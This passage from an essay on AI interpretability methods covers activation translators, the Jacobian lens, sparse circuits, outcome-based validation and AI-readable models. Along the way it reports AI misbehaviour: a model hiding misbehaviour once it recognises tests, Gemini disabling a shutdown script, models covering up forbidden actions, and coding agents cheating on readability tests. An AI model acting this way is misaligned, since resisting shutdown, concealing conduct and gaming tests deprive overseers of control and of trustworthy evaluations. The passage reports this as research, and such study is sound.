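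This protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance. The extra training gave no advantage for other words. A fact can also be readable without affecting the model's behaviour. In Dingeto's tests, changing the part of the activation that stored the chosen content hardly altered what the model did. The method could verify a fixed list of important facts, but it could not have revealed an unexpected cause such as the mistranslated training data.

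### How much internal activity is open to verbal report

All these methods produce words, so they may miss activity that doesn't correspond to anything a model could output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's activity it can report in words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, calculates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, without using a trained translator.

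For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activation at one position would change the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers, J:

J = average of ∂(final activation) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Multiplying an activation by J estimates its usual effect on the final layer, and the model's output step turns the result into a score for every word. The averaging removes effects specific to one text, so a high score means that the activation generally makes the model more likely to output the word, even if the model never outputs it in this text. Each word has its own direction in the space of activations. The team uses "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions, typically up to 25, can express.

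The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance of the activations. The team split the activation patterns for individual concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for 6–7% of the variance but had nearly all the influence on what the model reported. In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category such as sports and then named it. The researchers replaced the chosen item's pattern with another item's, swapping either the inside part or the outside part at equal strength. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the inside part, and in 5% when they swapped the outside part.

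Some of this follows from the definition, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The same directions also matter for silent reasoning, which is more surprising. When Claude is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" before the answer appears. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the answer became 6 when researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant". When they removed the whole J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and classified sentiment about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

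The remaining activity also contains information. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage while researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently represents the language in more than one way, and what it says about the language reflects only one of them.

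The lens also lets researchers test an explanation by intervention, as Šekrst and Geld demand. In the blackmail scenario, the J-space of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contained "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail. After researchers removed these and related patterns, it sometimes did. The patterns therefore affect its behaviour, but the experiment does not show whether they amount to a belief about being tested or only the recognition that the story is invented.

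An NLA can explain 60–80% of the variance, although at most 10% lies in the J-space. These figures come from studies of different models and layers, and they also measure different things. The NLA's reconstructor is a language model, so when it reads a description of a Spanish text, it can reproduce much of the activity that usually accompanies Spanish, including activity that the model being studied cannot report. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the description puts all of this activity into words.

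The basic lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. As *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out, it also identifies only which variables a model represents, not how the model computes them. The lens can show "spider" between the question and the answer, but researchers would still have to trace the circuit that leads from "web" to "spider" and from "spider" to 8.

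## What to ask for when no full explanation is available

None of these tools gives people a complete account of how a large model makes its predictions. People deciding whether to use a model can instead ask for a model simple enough to read, evidence that the predictions are good enough in practice, or an answer to one specific question about how the model works. Some researchers think a complete account is still worth pursuing.

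### Models that people can read

Rudin argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. How often a readable model does so depends on the data.

For tables of data, readable models can rank close to the best black-box models. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, compared 16 standard models on 65 datasets. TabPFN, a black-box network, predicted best, but additive models, which can be read as one curve per variable, also ranked well. Linear regression and small decision trees, which are even easier to read, ranked much lower. The study did not report the sizes of the models' errors, so it doesn't show how much accuracy someone would lose by choosing a readable model.

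A readable model can lose far more accuracy on images. Delavari's team verified five retinal features that could predict sex with an AUC of about 0.65 at best, compared with 0.97 for Google's network, so a doctor who insisted on a readable model would lose most of the signal.

A readable model of images or text might itself have to be a neural network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team wrote 20 simple tasks and, for each one, searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model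 with a similar loss.

One circuit uses only nine connections to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the quoted text.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and the model treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere, two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single open bracket in 10 tokens. The team therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the explanation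 was also useful for predicting errors in other models.

These models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they will probably never match the most capable models. Nobody has yet kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The team hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights in a sparse code model, only 15% reliably had a simple role.

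### Evidence from outcomes

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that no one is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. He argues that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, so a careful test of whether something works is a better reason to trust it than a plausible mechanism.

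A treatment with a plausible mechanism can still be deadly, as the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, shows. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. But 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam similarly conclude in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that hospitals should base their trust in a model on thorough validation, including in new groups of patients. They warn that when a heatmap highlights part of an X-ray, a doctor will tend to assume the model found what the doctor would have looked for there. They think explanations can still help developers find faults.

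The main weakness of this approach is that a trial supports conclusions only about conditions like its own. X-ray machines, patients and imaging practices differ between hospitals, whereas a drug is the same molecule everywhere. Korot's retinal network lost eight percentage points of accuracy at Moorfields, and the MIT team's fairness corrections did not always carry over to other hospitals. Hospitals therefore have to keep measuring outcomes for each group of patients after they start using a model.

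Trials also say little about rare failures. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may not be true for a language model that can recognise a test.

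### Discovering an idea and justifying it

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede applies an old distinction between how scientists come up with a hypothesis and how they justify believing it. He argues that a model's opacity matters much less when scientists use the model only to come up with a hypothesis.

One of his examples comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot from its geometric properties, then calculated which of these the prediction was most sensitive to. This led mathematicians to a conjecture connecting the two kinds of property. They found counterexamples to their first version, revised it and proved the result. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would be valid however the network worked. Importance scores were good enough here, despite their faults,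 because the proof did not rely on them being accurate.

Delavari's retinal study follows the same pattern, with new photographs in place of a proof. The distinction is less helpful if nobody can test the hypothesis independently, or if people want to rely on the prediction itself. A patient's diagnosis is usually a case of the latter. But a good record on similar patients can justify relying on a prediction without an explanation, as London argues. Three kinds of use therefore don't require people to know how a model works:

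- suggesting hypotheses that people then test by other means
- producing answers that people can check directly, such as proofs
- making routine predictions under conditions in which people have measured the outcomes and continue to do so.

Other uses require at least a partial explanation. A defendant who wants to contest a risk score needs to know which facts produced it, and the score's average accuracy doesn't show that. Scientists who want to know why a signal exists need evidence about the world as well as the model. Developers who worry that a model behaves well only in tests can't find out by running more tests of the same kind.

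### Enough understanding for a particular purpose

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a "proxy task" (a test on current models that measures progress), and then try the simplest methods first.

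Nanda and colleagues' main example is a problem with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of them, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic compared its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about real use, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misbehaviour then rose to about 8%. The researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of the model, and sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The subtracted direction may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the intervention caused the problem it seemed to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt this happened but think researchers should check for it.

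In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by also having to finish a set of maths problems. When they changed the prompt to state that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda expects such questions to matter if a company catches a model doing something suspicious, such as adding a security flaw to monitoring code, and has to establish whether it was merely confused.

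The team thinks complete explanations are out of reach for several reasons. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers remove one component of a network, others partly compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the component did. Current models also use tools and work through long sequences of steps, which makes a full explanation even longer. The team sees no sign that readable networks will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

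A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post objected that people rarely foresee the uses of important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work this way. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and want some researchers to keep following their curiosity. For anyone relying on these methods, I think a more worrying problem is that a method can stop working without warning if nobody knows why it works.

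Reading a model's written reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

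This is one reason Lindsey gives for a change in the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now prioritizes work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model at the time. The team already uses translations of internal activity in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

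### The case for complete mechanisms

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal that the other two companies have moved away from. Its author compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a little information but can be misleading about the whole. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the whole program as it runs, can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The author also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will fail.

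The essay cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The circuit published in 2022 for completing a sentence with "Mary" contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. The sparse models can do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But according to the essay, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised.

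One reply to the essay argues that no person could hold all the detail a large model contains. Someone might need only the details relevant to one question, but to be certain of the answer, they would have to show that nothing else in the network changes it. In the quotation-mark circuit, for example, the four main components have 41 connections and the circuit uses nine of them, so a full account of those components would also have to cover the other 32. The reply adds that if researchers settle for an answer that is probably right, it is unclear how their goal differs from the pragmatic one.

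*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers such doubts by comparing AI with biology. Biologists aren't discouraged by having to study systems that nobody designed, so AI researchers should be at least as ambitious. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people designed the training procedure but not the rule it produced. Still, AI researchers have far better access to what they study, since they can record every activation and repeat an experiment exactly.

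The most optimistic recent evidence concerns individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks arbitrarily mix unrelated concepts in one neuron. In a 2023 study Cammarata co-wrote, GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata puts the share that was interpretable at about 1.7%. In preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, each neuron's positive and negative activations were counted separately. About 90% of these had one main job, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The numbers depend on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the thesis as a working hypothesis.

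A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested AI-written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Using a description, a language model could tell texts that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because a description that is too broad can still score well against random texts, as in the earlier example of the word "stop". Writing new text from the description is a harder test, and it produced stronger activations than any found in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

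If these results hold up, researchers may be able to study a network without first building a separate dictionary of features. They would still have to explain how the neurons work together, and in Turner's tiny model the connections far outnumbered the units.

### Explanations written for AI agents

If a complete explanation is too long for people to read, an AI might still be able to read it. Singh and colleagues took a step towards this by designing models for AI agents to interpret. AI agents increasingly analyse data, but the readable models they use were built for people and often present their results as charts.

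The team first needed a way to measure how readable a model is to an AI. They wrote 200 tests, each of which fits a model to artificial data and gives a language model, usually GPT-4o, only the fitted model's printed description. One description was

y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01

GPT-4o then had to answer questions such as what the model predicts when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0. It passed three tests on this equation but failed a fourth, which required working backwards from a prediction to the input, although the equation contains all the information needed to do this.

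Next, the team had coding agents (Claude Code and Codex) invent new types of model. An agent edited the code that fits a model and prints its description, a program measured the model's prediction error and readability, and the agent tried again. Nine runs produced 467 models. The table compares two of them with standard models. A rank of 0 is best, and the readability scores come from 157 tests that the agents had not seen.

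| Model | Average rank for prediction | Readability tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% |
| Linear regression; small decision tree | 0.60–0.82 | 69%; 66% |
| HingeEBM (designed by Claude Code) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (designed by Codex) | 0.36 | 80% |

HingeEBM seems to combine nearly the best predictions with a very readable description, but the equation it prints is a simplified version of the more precise model it uses to make predictions. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each unit of an input from 0 to 5, then stays level up to 10. The best-fitting straight line over the whole range has a slope of 1, which is easy to read but wrong almost everywhere, because the real slope is 2 below 5 and 0 above it. Rudin objects to this sort of explanation, which approximates a model that the reader doesn't see.

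The new models helped AI agents analyse data. The team gave ten of the models to four agents working on 13 datasets, each with a research question that experts had already answered. The four agents' scores for correctness, completeness and clarity rose by 73%, 47%, 32% and 8%, with the smallest gain for the strongest agent. Pointing the weaker agents to existing packages of readable models made no clear difference. But GPT-4o graded the analyses, and the models had been optimised for GPT-4o to read, so its preferences may account for some of the gain.

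Some of the coding agents cheated by writing answers to the readability tests into the models' printed descriptions, which their instructions forbade. These models scored well on the 43 tests available during development and much worse on the 157 new ones.

Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can read the descriptions. Many are short equations, so people probably can. A list of millions of labelled connections in a language model would be a better example of an account that only an AI could follow. On Beisbart's view, understanding includes being able to draw inferences from an explanation. A person who has to ask an AI for every inference doesn't understand the model in this sense, and has to trust the AI's claims about it.

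The AI could still use the long account to give people short answers, such as "this classifier relies on the direction of the X-ray beam". If true, that answer would explain something to a radiologist. The radiologist can't check it by reading the millions of connections behind it, but there are other ways to check.

### What people can still check

People can test an explanation's predictions on new cases without understanding how an AI arrived at the explanation. They need to write the predictions down first and choose cases on which rival explanations disagree, such as the people in Rudin's re-arrest data who don't fit the usual correlation between race and criminal history. People discovered the coding agents' cheating in a similar way. They could see that the scores fell on new tests without understanding the agents' models.

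People can also test an explanation by changing the cause it names. If the explanation is right, the output should change in the predicted direction, as Gemini's did when the prompt was clarified. Comparing the result with the effects of other changes of the same size helps rule out that any disturbance would have had the same effect.

Finally, people can compare methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what their translator suggested about Claude Opus 4.6 with other techniques, and in the case of the Russian replies they found the faulty training examples themselves. How much agreement is worth depends on whether the methods make independent mistakes. Suppose two methods each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so an answer on which they agree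 is correct with probability

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

If two translators always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 80%. Translators that started as copies of the same language model may be closer to this case than to one where their mistakes are independent.
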